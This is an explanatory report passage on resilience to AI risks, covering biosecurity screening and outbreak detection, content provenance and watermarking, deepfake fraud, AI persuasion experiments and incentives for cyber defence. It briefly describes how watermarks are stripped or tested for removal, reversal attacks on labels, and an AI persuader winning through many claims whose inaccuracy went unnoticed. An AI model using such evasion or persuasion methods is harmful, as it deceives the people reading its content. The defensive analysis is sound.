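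The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. The text, published by the Council of the European Union, warns that different or missing national rules raise costs and "weaken prevention". Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that national health ministers did not debate it until June 2026, and the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* notes that Parliament must also agree.

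RAND estimates that, over ten years, voluntary guidance would bring the EU net benefits of €193 million a year, and a funding condition like the American one about €1.1 billion. Mandatory screening would bring about €4.6 billion, with €6 of losses avoided for every €1 spent. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the study, and the amounts depend on guesses about rare disasters. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because each gap in coverage makes the rest of the system less useful.

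A supplier that refuses a suspicious order protects itself, but it might protect everyone by also reporting the customer to the police. Monrad and colleagues call such reporting an increasingly crucial addition to refusals, and they want to gather warning signs from other businesses, such as contract laboratories.

### Finding an outbreak early

Screening covers only one way of obtaining a dangerous germ and does nothing about natural epidemics, so Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. These defences don't depend on cooperation from AI companies or DNA suppliers.

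Doctors normally notice a new disease when unusual cases reach hospital. Most laboratory tests look for a particular germ, so they can miss one that nobody expects. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, such as sewage or swabs from travellers, and software searches the results for anything new or suspicious.

Sewage testing has already provided useful warnings. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewers before doctors had seen anyone paralysed, and the health service offered children extra vaccine doses. But the scientists were looking specifically for polio, which is much easier than spotting an unknown virus. Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless microbes, so laboratories must sequence an enormous amount of it to find a rare new virus. This method, called metagenomic monitoring, works in pilot projects,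 but no country can yet count on it to catch a new outbreak early.

Official interest is growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is "structurally incapable" of detecting certain kinds of threat. In July, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) set out a new British approach to monitoring. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on earlier detection and faster treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is mostly computing and free use of their models, so most of it can't be spent on sampling stations or nurses.

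The value of early detection depends on how fast the disease spreads. While an outbreak is growing steadily:

days gained = doubling time × log₂(cases at late detection ÷ cases at early detection)

Suppose hospitals would notice an outbreak after 10,000 infections, and sewage monitoring could find it after 100. The outbreak has to double about 6.6 times to grow a hundredfold. If it doubles every four days, monitoring gives about 27 days' extra warning. If it doubles every two days, the gain is about 13 days. If collecting and analysing the samples takes a week, the 27 days would fall to 20.

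Twenty-seven days is short compared with the 326 days that the Covid-19 vaccine took, and about a quarter of the 100-day target that the G7 governments backed in 2021 for future vaccines. In 100 days, an outbreak that doubles every four days would double 25 times, growing from 100 infections to 3.4 billion if nothing slowed it. A real outbreak would slow down before then as people became immune or stayed at home, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for most people.

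Early warning therefore helps mainly by letting people slow the disease sooner. Suppose that after detection, masks, testing and isolation stretch the doubling time to 20 days. The outbreak would then double only five times in the 100 days before a vaccine was ready. An outbreak caught at 100 infections would reach 3,200, compared with 320,000 for one caught at 10,000. But governments have to act on the warning. In 2020 many waited until March to impose strong measures, two months after the virus's sequence became public.

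The calculation doesn't apply to a disease that doesn't spread between people, such as anthrax. Everyone affected may already have breathed in the pathogen by the time a laboratory detects it, so the warning is useful mainly for starting treatment.

### Respirators and clean air

A good respirator works against an airborne germ even if nobody has identified it. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of very small test particles, and reusable rubber ones can do better and last for years. Both must fit closely, and people have to keep them on.

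Evidence from daily life is weaker than these laboratory figures. In a large trial in Bangladeshi villages, free masks and encouragement raised mask wearing from 13% to 42% of people, and confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 fell by about 9%. The trial promoted ordinary masks rather than constant use of respirators, so it probably understates what respirators could do in a severe epidemic. Supply was a more basic problem in 2020. That March, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a full-blown pandemic. The equipment already exists, but a country has to buy enough of it in advance.

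Cleaning indoor air takes less effort from people because it works while they do other things. Buildings can bring in more fresh air, filter the air or kill germs with ultraviolet light. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne germs is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the old, so raising that rate from two air changes an hour to eight cuts the concentration to about a quarter.

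Suppose each infected person infects two others, and half of those infections spread through indoor air that could be made cleaner. If cleaner air prevents three-quarters of these, each person infects 1.25 others, and the epidemic still grows, but more slowly. If respirators then prevent a quarter of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.94 and the epidemic shrinks. Without cleaner air, the same respirators would only reduce the number to 1.5, so stopping this outbreak takes both defences.

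Trials in real buildings have had weaker results. In the early 1940s, ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia greatly reduced the spread of measles. Later school trials found much smaller effects, perhaps because the children also met on buses and elsewhere. A recent trial in Australian care homes found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, though another analysis suggested a modest one.

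Filters and ventilation are ready to install now. Far-UVC lamps, a newer kind of ultraviolet lamp, seem safer to use in occupied rooms because their light barely penetrates the skin. In a British test in a room-sized chamber, the lamps removed about 98% of airborne bacteria. Researchers still need to find out how much disease the lamps prevent in ordinary buildings and how best to deal with the ozone they produce.

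### Can AI make vaccines arrive sooner?

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was a small part of the delay in 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. Trials took most of the remaining time, and making and delivering enough doses then took many more months.

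If AI had cut the design time to zero, the vaccine would have arrived only a few days sooner. To reach 100 days, governments would also need trial sites on standby, regulators who had agreed in advance what evidence they would accept, and factories ready to switch production. The British laboratory plans to work with the country's medicines regulator, which is a sensible place to start.

Covid-19 was also a fairly favourable case, because scientists had studied related viruses for years and knew which part of this one to target. There is still no vaccine against HIV after four decades of research. AI could be most valuable in helping scientists prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak. But the 100-day target is still an aspiration, and it would be unwise to plan on meeting it for an unfamiliar disease.

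### Why restriction matters more in biology

Doctors can't repair weaknesses in people's immune systems the way Mozilla repairs Firefox, so using AI to discover new dangers helps defenders less in biology than in software. A government that learns how to make a virus more dangerous might still be years from a vaccine, and publishing the research would help attackers sooner than defenders.

Failures are also harder to reverse than in cybersecurity. A hospital can restore stolen or encrypted records from a copy, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, and the deaths it causes are permanent. Since a single successful attack could be catastrophic, it makes sense to reduce the number of attempts as well, even with restrictions that only work some of the time.

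Restrictions in biology can also burden honest people less than restrictions in cybersecurity. Software engineers and hackers both need models that find flaws, but most people who use AI never need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and most people who order DNA don't want sequences that should worry a supplier. Companies can check the few researchers who need such help or order such sequences. These checks still burden useful research, since the researchers who face the most questions include those working on vaccines.

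The American government has gone beyond checks for some research. In July it approved a policy that replaces the previous oversight rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, called some categories of research "too risky to pursue", such as experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. If nobody does an experiment, terrorists can't copy its result and no germ can escape from it by accident.

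Restrictions on physical supplies will probably also last longer than restrictions on AI models. Open-weight models tend to match closed ones within months, much faster than a country can fit air filters or build vaccine factories. Someone with a downloaded model still needs materials, equipment and skill, and suppliers can refuse to provide the materials and equipment. A government with its own laboratories can avoid this obstacle, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Benchtop machines may gradually remove the obstacle for others as they become cheaper and more capable. Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if technology weakened it enough. Defence would then have to rely more on respirators and air filters.

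## Can marking and signing content protect people from AI deception?

Most technology against AI deception, unlike a respirator, has to identify the threat. It tries to show that a picture, recording or text came from a machine, or that it came from somebody trustworthy. This may help against a fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice, because he is lying about who is speaking. It helps much less against a chatbot that openly argues for a tax rise.

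### Signed records

Provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how people changed it. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, explain the method, which works roughly like this:

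1. A camera or an AI tool makes a file and writes a record of how it did so, called a manifest.
2. The tool ties the manifest to the file's exact contents and adds a digital signature made with a private key. Someone who stole the key, or broke the mathematics behind it, could forge the signature.
3. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program records the change and signs again.
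4. A viewer's software checks the signatures against a list of trusted signers and displays the history.

A valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture is true. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake. C2PA (2025) describes its records only as a check on whether the information is well formed and free from tampering.

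A missing record proves almost nothing, because most files never had one and anyone can strip it out. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that platforms may lose the record by accident when they re-encode an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since, but it shows that a valid record can fail to reach viewers.

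### Watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a platform discards the record. An encoder changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder looks for the pattern. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added Google's version, SynthID, to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July, alongside C2PA records.

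A text watermark is in the choice of words. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, and the watermarking system uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly. Someone with the key can later check whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. According to Anthropic's account, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, its watermark for Claude adds no hidden characters and can't be traced to a user. Short passages contain too few word choices to measure. The experts who drafted the European code on marking settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which is much longer than a text message from a fraudster pretending to be somebody's daughter.

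Finding a watermark suggests that a particular company's model helped make the content, though the model may not have done much. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that a person wrote and Claude only tidied could carry the mark. Failing to find a watermark doesn't show that a human did the work, since Anthropic says its key can't detect text from a different AI (quoted in Android Authority).

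Watermarks are also fairly easy to damage. Young and colleagues cite research that removed them almost perfectly from images and audio with little loss of quality, and they expect skilled attackers to defeat even the best ones. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for text. The company's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of other text. When a quarter of the words were changed, it caught 17%.

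Suppose an editor checks 1,000 such passages, of which OpenAI's models wrote 100. The detector correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of its flags are right. If the writers had changed a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only 17, and about 65% of its flags would be right. The editor would learn even less from the absence of a flag, because 83 of the 974 unflagged passages, or 8.5%, would still be OpenAI's, compared with the 10% share the editor knew before checking.

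Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with signed records. The watermark carries an identification number, so if a platform strips the signed record, software can use the number to fetch a stored copy. This works well for accidental losses but doesn't help when somebody removes both the record and the watermark.

### Detection after the fact

Other tools work without the cooperation of whoever made the content. Fingerprinting computes a code from a picture and compares it with a database of codes for known pictures. This helps find copies of an illegal image that someone has already reported, but it cannot detect a new fake, because the database has no entry for it.

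AI detectors instead learn from examples what fakes tend to look or sound like. They are the only one of these methods that could catch a new fake from a generator whose developer doesn't cooperate, but they do badly on fakes unlike the ones they learned from. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built the test set *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored lower on it than on older test sets, by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video on a standard measure of accuracy. Commercial detectors did better, though still worse than human forensic analysts. A detector's score can be a reason to examine a recording more closely, but it is a poor reason on its own to accuse somebody of faking it.

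| Method | What a positive result shows | What no result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed record | A known signer vouched for this history, and the file hasn't changed since | Nothing about whether the file is real |
| Watermark | One company's tool probably processed the content | The content came from elsewhere, or somebody damaged the mark |
| AI detector | The content resembles fakes the detector has learned from | The content is real, or it is a new kind of fake |

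### Generators that don't cooperate

A criminal who wants an unmarked fake can use a generator that doesn't add marks, or run an open-source image generator at home and leave out the marking step. OpenAI's public checking tool finds a signal only if OpenAI processed the file and the signal is still there. The complaint that rules bind only those who comply is largely right for this kind of deception.

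Still, the European Union and California both now require marking:

| Where | From | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers of new AI systems must mark generated images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect it. People who use AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes |
| EU | 2 December 2026 | The marking duty also covers systems that were on the market before 2 August |
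| California | 2 August 2026 | Providers must put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video, and offer a free checking tool |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Large platforms must show users the provenance data they find. Hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that leave no disclosure |
| California | 1 January 2028 | New cameras and recorders must let users add provenance data |

The EU's December date comes from a July amendment that gave older systems four extra months, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The extension ended on schedule, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Content already circulating before August needs no mark, so a lot of unmarked AI material will remain legal.

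California also delayed its law by seven months, then rewrote it within weeks of its taking effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes, which became law on 30 September. The duties now apply to public generators of any size, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that this is feasible against a skilled attacker.

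The EU's voluntary code of practice shows who is willing to cooperate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek or Z.ai (European Commission, 2026). The legal duty applies to anyone offering a system in the EU, whether or not they sign, but European regulators will find it much easier to fine Microsoft than an anonymous developer abroad.

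California is trying to reach those developers by regulating the sites that host their generators. From January, a site may not knowingly offer a generator that adds no disclosures, according to CalMatters' digest of the 2025 bill. This will make such generators less convenient to find, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and users may be able to switch off the marking in generators that comply.

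Marking is more useful against careless deception than against planned fraud. Most people who share a striking AI picture made it with an ordinary product and never thought about removing the mark. If a platform labelled all these pictures, its users would see many fewer unlabelled fakes. But users can't see the hidden mark unless someone turns it into a visible label. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can fully obey the European marking rule while a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

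Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public watermark detector to test whether they have removed a mark. OpenAI is giving researchers first access to its text detector, and California now lets companies put reasonable limits on their detection tools to prevent misuse. The people who most need to check a suspicious message may therefore be the last to get a tool to do so.

### Signing what is real

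The alternative is to sign authentic material instead of marking fakes. A newspaper wants readers to know that a photograph is its own, so nobody needs to force it to sign. A forger who refuses to cooperate only ends up with an unsigned file. Young and colleagues expect attention to shift to this approach, and they list recent cameras and phones that can sign what they record, including models from Canon, Leica and Nikon and Google's Pixel 10.

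The weak point is the device that signs the content. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't support a high-confidence result, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They want manufacturers to keep the signing key in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service for the Z6 III, a camera on their list, after a user got it to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

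Signing has a less obvious drawback for people who don't do it. Suppose 1,000 pictures of a protest are circulating, of which 50 are fake and unsigned. If a tenth of the 950 real ones are signed, about 5.5% of the unsigned pictures are fake. If nine-tenths of the real ones are signed, the share rises to about 34%. Viewers then have good reason to be more suspicious of unsigned pictures, even though about two-thirds of them are real. The people who took the real ones may have old phones, or may fear that a signature would help the police find them. A politician caught on an unsigned recording could also cite the missing signature to claim that the recording is fake.

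Newspapers can reduce this problem by checking a witness's picture and then adding their own signature. The C2PA standard lets people sign material after it is made, but this approach protects only the pictures that reach a newspaper.

Attackers can also misuse the labels to make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For instance, someone could take a genuine photograph of a beating, use an AI tool to alter a patch of sky, and circulate the result. Software would correctly report that AI had modified the picture, and many viewers would conclude that the beating never happened. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture changed. That would help viewers who looked closely, but a short "AI" label would still be misleading.

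### Do labels change what people believe?

Marking and signing content can protect people somewhat, but how much depends on the label. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on posts in two experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with a post, while warnings that the content might mislead had more effect.

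A deepfake can still influence people who believe a warning that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants who read and believed the warning still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make written arguments less persuasive by giving about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on four policies. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, even though almost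 everyone believed the label they saw.

These results are more consistent than they may seem. A video of a confession is evidence only if the confession happened, so learning that a machine made the video should destroy its value as evidence. An argument for a policy, however, can be just as good or bad whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Impersonation

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with several apparent colleagues, who were all deepfakes. In *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), the European Commission lists fraud and impersonation among the dangers its marking rules are meant to address. But marks wouldn't have helped much here, because criminals can choose a tool that adds none, and an employee in a live meeting has no file to check.

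A rule against sending money based on a call alone could have stopped the payment. In a call-back check, the employee hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number the firm already has on file, not one from the suspicious message. An attacker who can perfectly copy the chief financial officer's face and voice still can't answer her phone unless he has also taken control of it. Families can do something similar with an agreed password.

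People can also check a caller's identity by asking about a shared memory. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari got calls from someone who sounded convincingly like the company's chief executive and wanted help with a secret deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The executive didn't have to work out whether the voice was synthetic, though one success doesn't show how reliable such questions are.

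Call-backs needn't slow a business much. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments a month and checks only those to a new account or with changed bank details, say 20. At ten minutes each, the checks take a little over three hours a month. It is harder to get junior staff to insist on the check when someone on screen who appears to be their boss says there is no time.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 more hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Fraudsters depend on urgency, and the delay gives the victim time to talk to somebody else. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have also had to check whether the name a customer enters matches the account before sending the money. The security keys in the hospital example provide a similar check for logins, because they respond only to the genuine website, however convincing the fake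 one is.

All of these measures work even when a fraudster uses an unmarked open-weight model, because none of them depends on recognising AI. They work less well when nobody is pretending to be someone the victim knows. Call-backs don't help then, because there is no real acquaintance to check with. In many investment scams, the victim has chatted with the fraudster for weeks, wants to pay, and may lie to the bank about the reason. Some fraudsters will also turn to less careful targets, as card thieves did.

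### Persuasion by a machine that admits what it is

When a chatbot argues openly for a policy, there is no hidden origin for provenance to expose. The best evidence on how well such arguments work comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

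The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21 pence.

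The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

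Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra generosity had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, and few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. A single conversation therefore looks like a modest threat to settled opinions. The threat could be greater in the last days before a close election, or if people talk politics with the same chatbot every week.

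Slowing the AI down removed its advantage in the experiment. But only the company that runs a model can impose such a limit, and a campaign with an open-weight model could ignore it. Platforms can verify accounts to make it harder to reach people, which would hamper a covert network of bots more than a party's official chatbot. A campaign's opponents can also respond with their own AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give the companies behind the models considerable power, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

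## Who will install defences, and does that itself take rules?

A firm that calls a supplier back to check a large invoice before paying it protects its own money, so it has good reason to make the call. Many other defences mainly protect somebody else. For example, a hospital that fixes security flaws in its computers may protect a clinic that those computers would have infected, but the clinic pays nothing towards the work.

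Suppose a security measure costs a firm €300,000 and cuts the likelihood of a breach by ten percentage points. A breach would cost society €10 million, of which the firm would bear €1 million. On average, the measure would save the firm €100,000, so a firm that counts only its own losses wouldn't buy it. Society as a whole would save an average of €1 million, more than three times the price. Better advice wouldn't change the firm's decision, because the firm has calculated its own losses correctly.

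Something has to make up the missing €200,000:

| Approach | What it would take in this example |
| --- | --- |
| Liability | The firm must expect to pay at least €2 million of the €9 million that a breach costs other people |
| A legal duty with fines | An expected fine of €200,000, such as a 5% chance of paying €4 million |
| A subsidy | €200,000 |
| Insurance | A €300,000 cut in the premium, though an insurer that covers only the firm's own loss saves just €100,000 |

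Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for society's resilience to AI as a whole. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation invests too little in it, and AI developers bear only part of the harm their systems might cause. One organisation's preparations can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights ran late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

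### Organisations that attackers used to overlook

The gap is widest at the many organisations that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls trailing-edge, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install security updates. The paper cites British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which adds a second check to a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

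Many of these organisations have been betting that nobody will attack them, and the paper accepts that this was often a reasonable bet. Skilled hackers were scarce, partly because software companies paid them well for legitimate work, and investigators could identify repeat offenders by their habits. AI makes the bet worse because it can do much of the skilled work, help beginners, and write new attack code that contains fewer clues about who wrote it.

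Even a large company can leave a known flaw unrepaired. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, about a serious flaw in a piece of open-source software. Equifax repaired most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers began attacking through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million people. The company took 76 days to notice the attack. Auditors had recommended years earlier that Equifax automate its patching and keep a complete list of its systems, but it had done neither.

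Ordinary precautions still seem to work against AI. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports British government tests in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network from start to finish. The same model struggled against a hardened network with active defenders.

*Uplifted Attackers* recommends five first steps for a weak organisation:

- Give one senior person the authority to order security changes.
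- Measure how long patches take to reach every machine.
- List all systems, including forgotten ones.
- Check suppliers' security records before buying.
- Use AI to review new code.

All of these are ordinary, and AI could help with the list by scanning the network for machines that staff have forgotten. But every organisation's network is different, so somebody has to fit the tools to each one. The paper warns against waiting for an attack before starting. Repairs can take years, and if many organisations start hiring at once, they may not find enough security staff.

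The exploitation figures for 2026 don't show whether the paper is right about a surge in attacks on such organisations, because they count the flaws attackers used rather than the organisations attacked. Attackers can use one old flaw in thousands of break-ins.

### Security as a condition of sale

A shopper choosing between two smart door locks can compare prices but can't easily tell which has the safer software. A manufacturer that spends more on security may therefore lose sales. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) tackles this by setting minimum standards for nearly all hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Makers must design their products securely and fix flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

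Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but the duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, one online form sends the report to the agency and to the national response teams wherever the product is on sale. These reports can describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so a leak would help attackers. National teams may delay passing them on in exceptional cases.

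Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million, which should be enough to make its managers take the duties seriously.

Nobody can yet measure whether the act makes products safer. The first technical standard telling companies how to comply came out on 18 November, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Apart from the reporting duty, the act also doesn't apply to most products sold before December 2027. A router sold in November 2027 could run for ten years without the act ever requiring its maker to provide a security update.

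Open-source software needed different treatment, because a fine would probably drive volunteers away rather than improve their code. The act doesn't apply to people who only contribute code to other people's projects. Foundations that support commercially important projects have lighter duties and face no fines. But a company that builds open-source code into its product must report any flaw it finds to the maintainers and share any fix it writes. That could help the volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, though they would still have to check the fixes.

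The act requires makers to supply updates, but it doesn't require customers to install them. It would have done little about WannaCry, since Microsoft had already published a fix. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires larger organisations in sectors such as health and energy to manage their own security risks. Countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

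### Making somebody pay for the harm

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company and makes it pay if they fail. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. The maker is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't negligent. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that the maker can be liable for a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. It remains liable even if a hacker exploited the defect, although a victim who carelessly ignored an update may get less compensation.

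The directive covers only part of the harm that a breach does to outsiders. It applies to injury to people but not to money that an AI agent loses for its user (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). A patient injured by a hacked medical device might therefore have a claim, but a hospital couldn't use the directive to recover income lost from cancelled operations. Some countries are also late in putting the directive into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its bill to parliament. In October, members of the European Parliament were still arguing over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

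American software makers usually disclaim liability in their licence terms. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to stop this, but never got a law through Congress. *Uplifted Attackers* instead suggests letting people sue an organisation that loses their data if its security fell below a legal minimum.

Such payments can be small. Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million in compensation, about $2.60 for each person whose records the hackers stole. Victims often can't prove which of several breaches led to a particular fraud, so courts may never assign most of the cost to any company. A company also can't pay more than it has, so in the opening example, a firm with less than €3 million would rationally skip the measure however much it owed after a breach.

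There is some evidence that shifting costs or exposing failures changes behaviour. American shops bought chip readers once the card networks made them pay for counterfeit fraud. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The gain is modest, but a notification law is one of the cheapest rules a government can pass.

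Insurance is often proposed as a gentler alternative to rules, since insurers can refuse to cover firms that lack basic protections. Many insurers began to require two-factor authentication after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. But a 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that insurance had improved security less than governments had hoped. Insurers also have no reason to prevent losses they don't cover, which include most harm to outsiders unless the law makes the firm liable for it.

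Insurers are wary of state attackers, too. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. They settled in 2024 after losing in two courts. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members to exclude the worst state-backed attacks from cyber policies. Insurance is therefore weakest against state-backed attackers, who are also among the hardest for the law to punish.

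### Public money and donations

Threatening to fine an organisation won't make it buy a defence it can't afford. *Uplifted Attackers* proposes that governments subsidise security checks for small organisations or carry out the checks themselves. In one example, a €200,000 subsidy would save society €1 million. It is hard to direct subsidies to the firms that need them without also paying those that would have acted anyway.

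Public agencies are poorly placed to take on much more of this work. America's CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That April, the contract behind the world's main public list of software flaws came within a day of lapsing before the agency extended it. In September the agency stopped funding a centre that had given free security help to state and local governments. All this happened before AI doubled the number of flaws defenders had to deal with.

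Bengio and colleagues list several sums that companies, foundations and governments had committed by early 2026:

| Source | Sum | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Several causes, including technical work on AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | Public understanding of AI, community projects, economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
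| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants for protecting social systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on techniques such as watermarks, and public education |

The first figure is far larger than the others, but it is a pledge that also covers work on curing diseases, so it is a poor guide to how much will go to defences. Hardly any of the other money would help a hospital install updates. For comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone.

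Donations suit defences that everyone can share. One repair to a widely used open-source program can protect millions of computers, but no single user has much reason to pay for it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in such software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. This is good evidence that prize money can produce a cheap tool, but it doesn't show that maintainers will use it. Bengio and colleagues also find little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

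Defenders who rely on a model that a company gives them also depend on that company and its government. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to 150 more organisations in 15 countries in June 2026. In the same month, the American order on foreign users took two of the company's newer models offline for everyone. A European power company would be unwise to rely solely on a model that the American government can withdraw overnight.

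### Paying for defences that don't arm attackers

Money for defence can also strengthen attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that a tool for finding software flaws can help people exploit them, and that a system that helps a government analyse large amounts of data could also help it spy on its citizens. They cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

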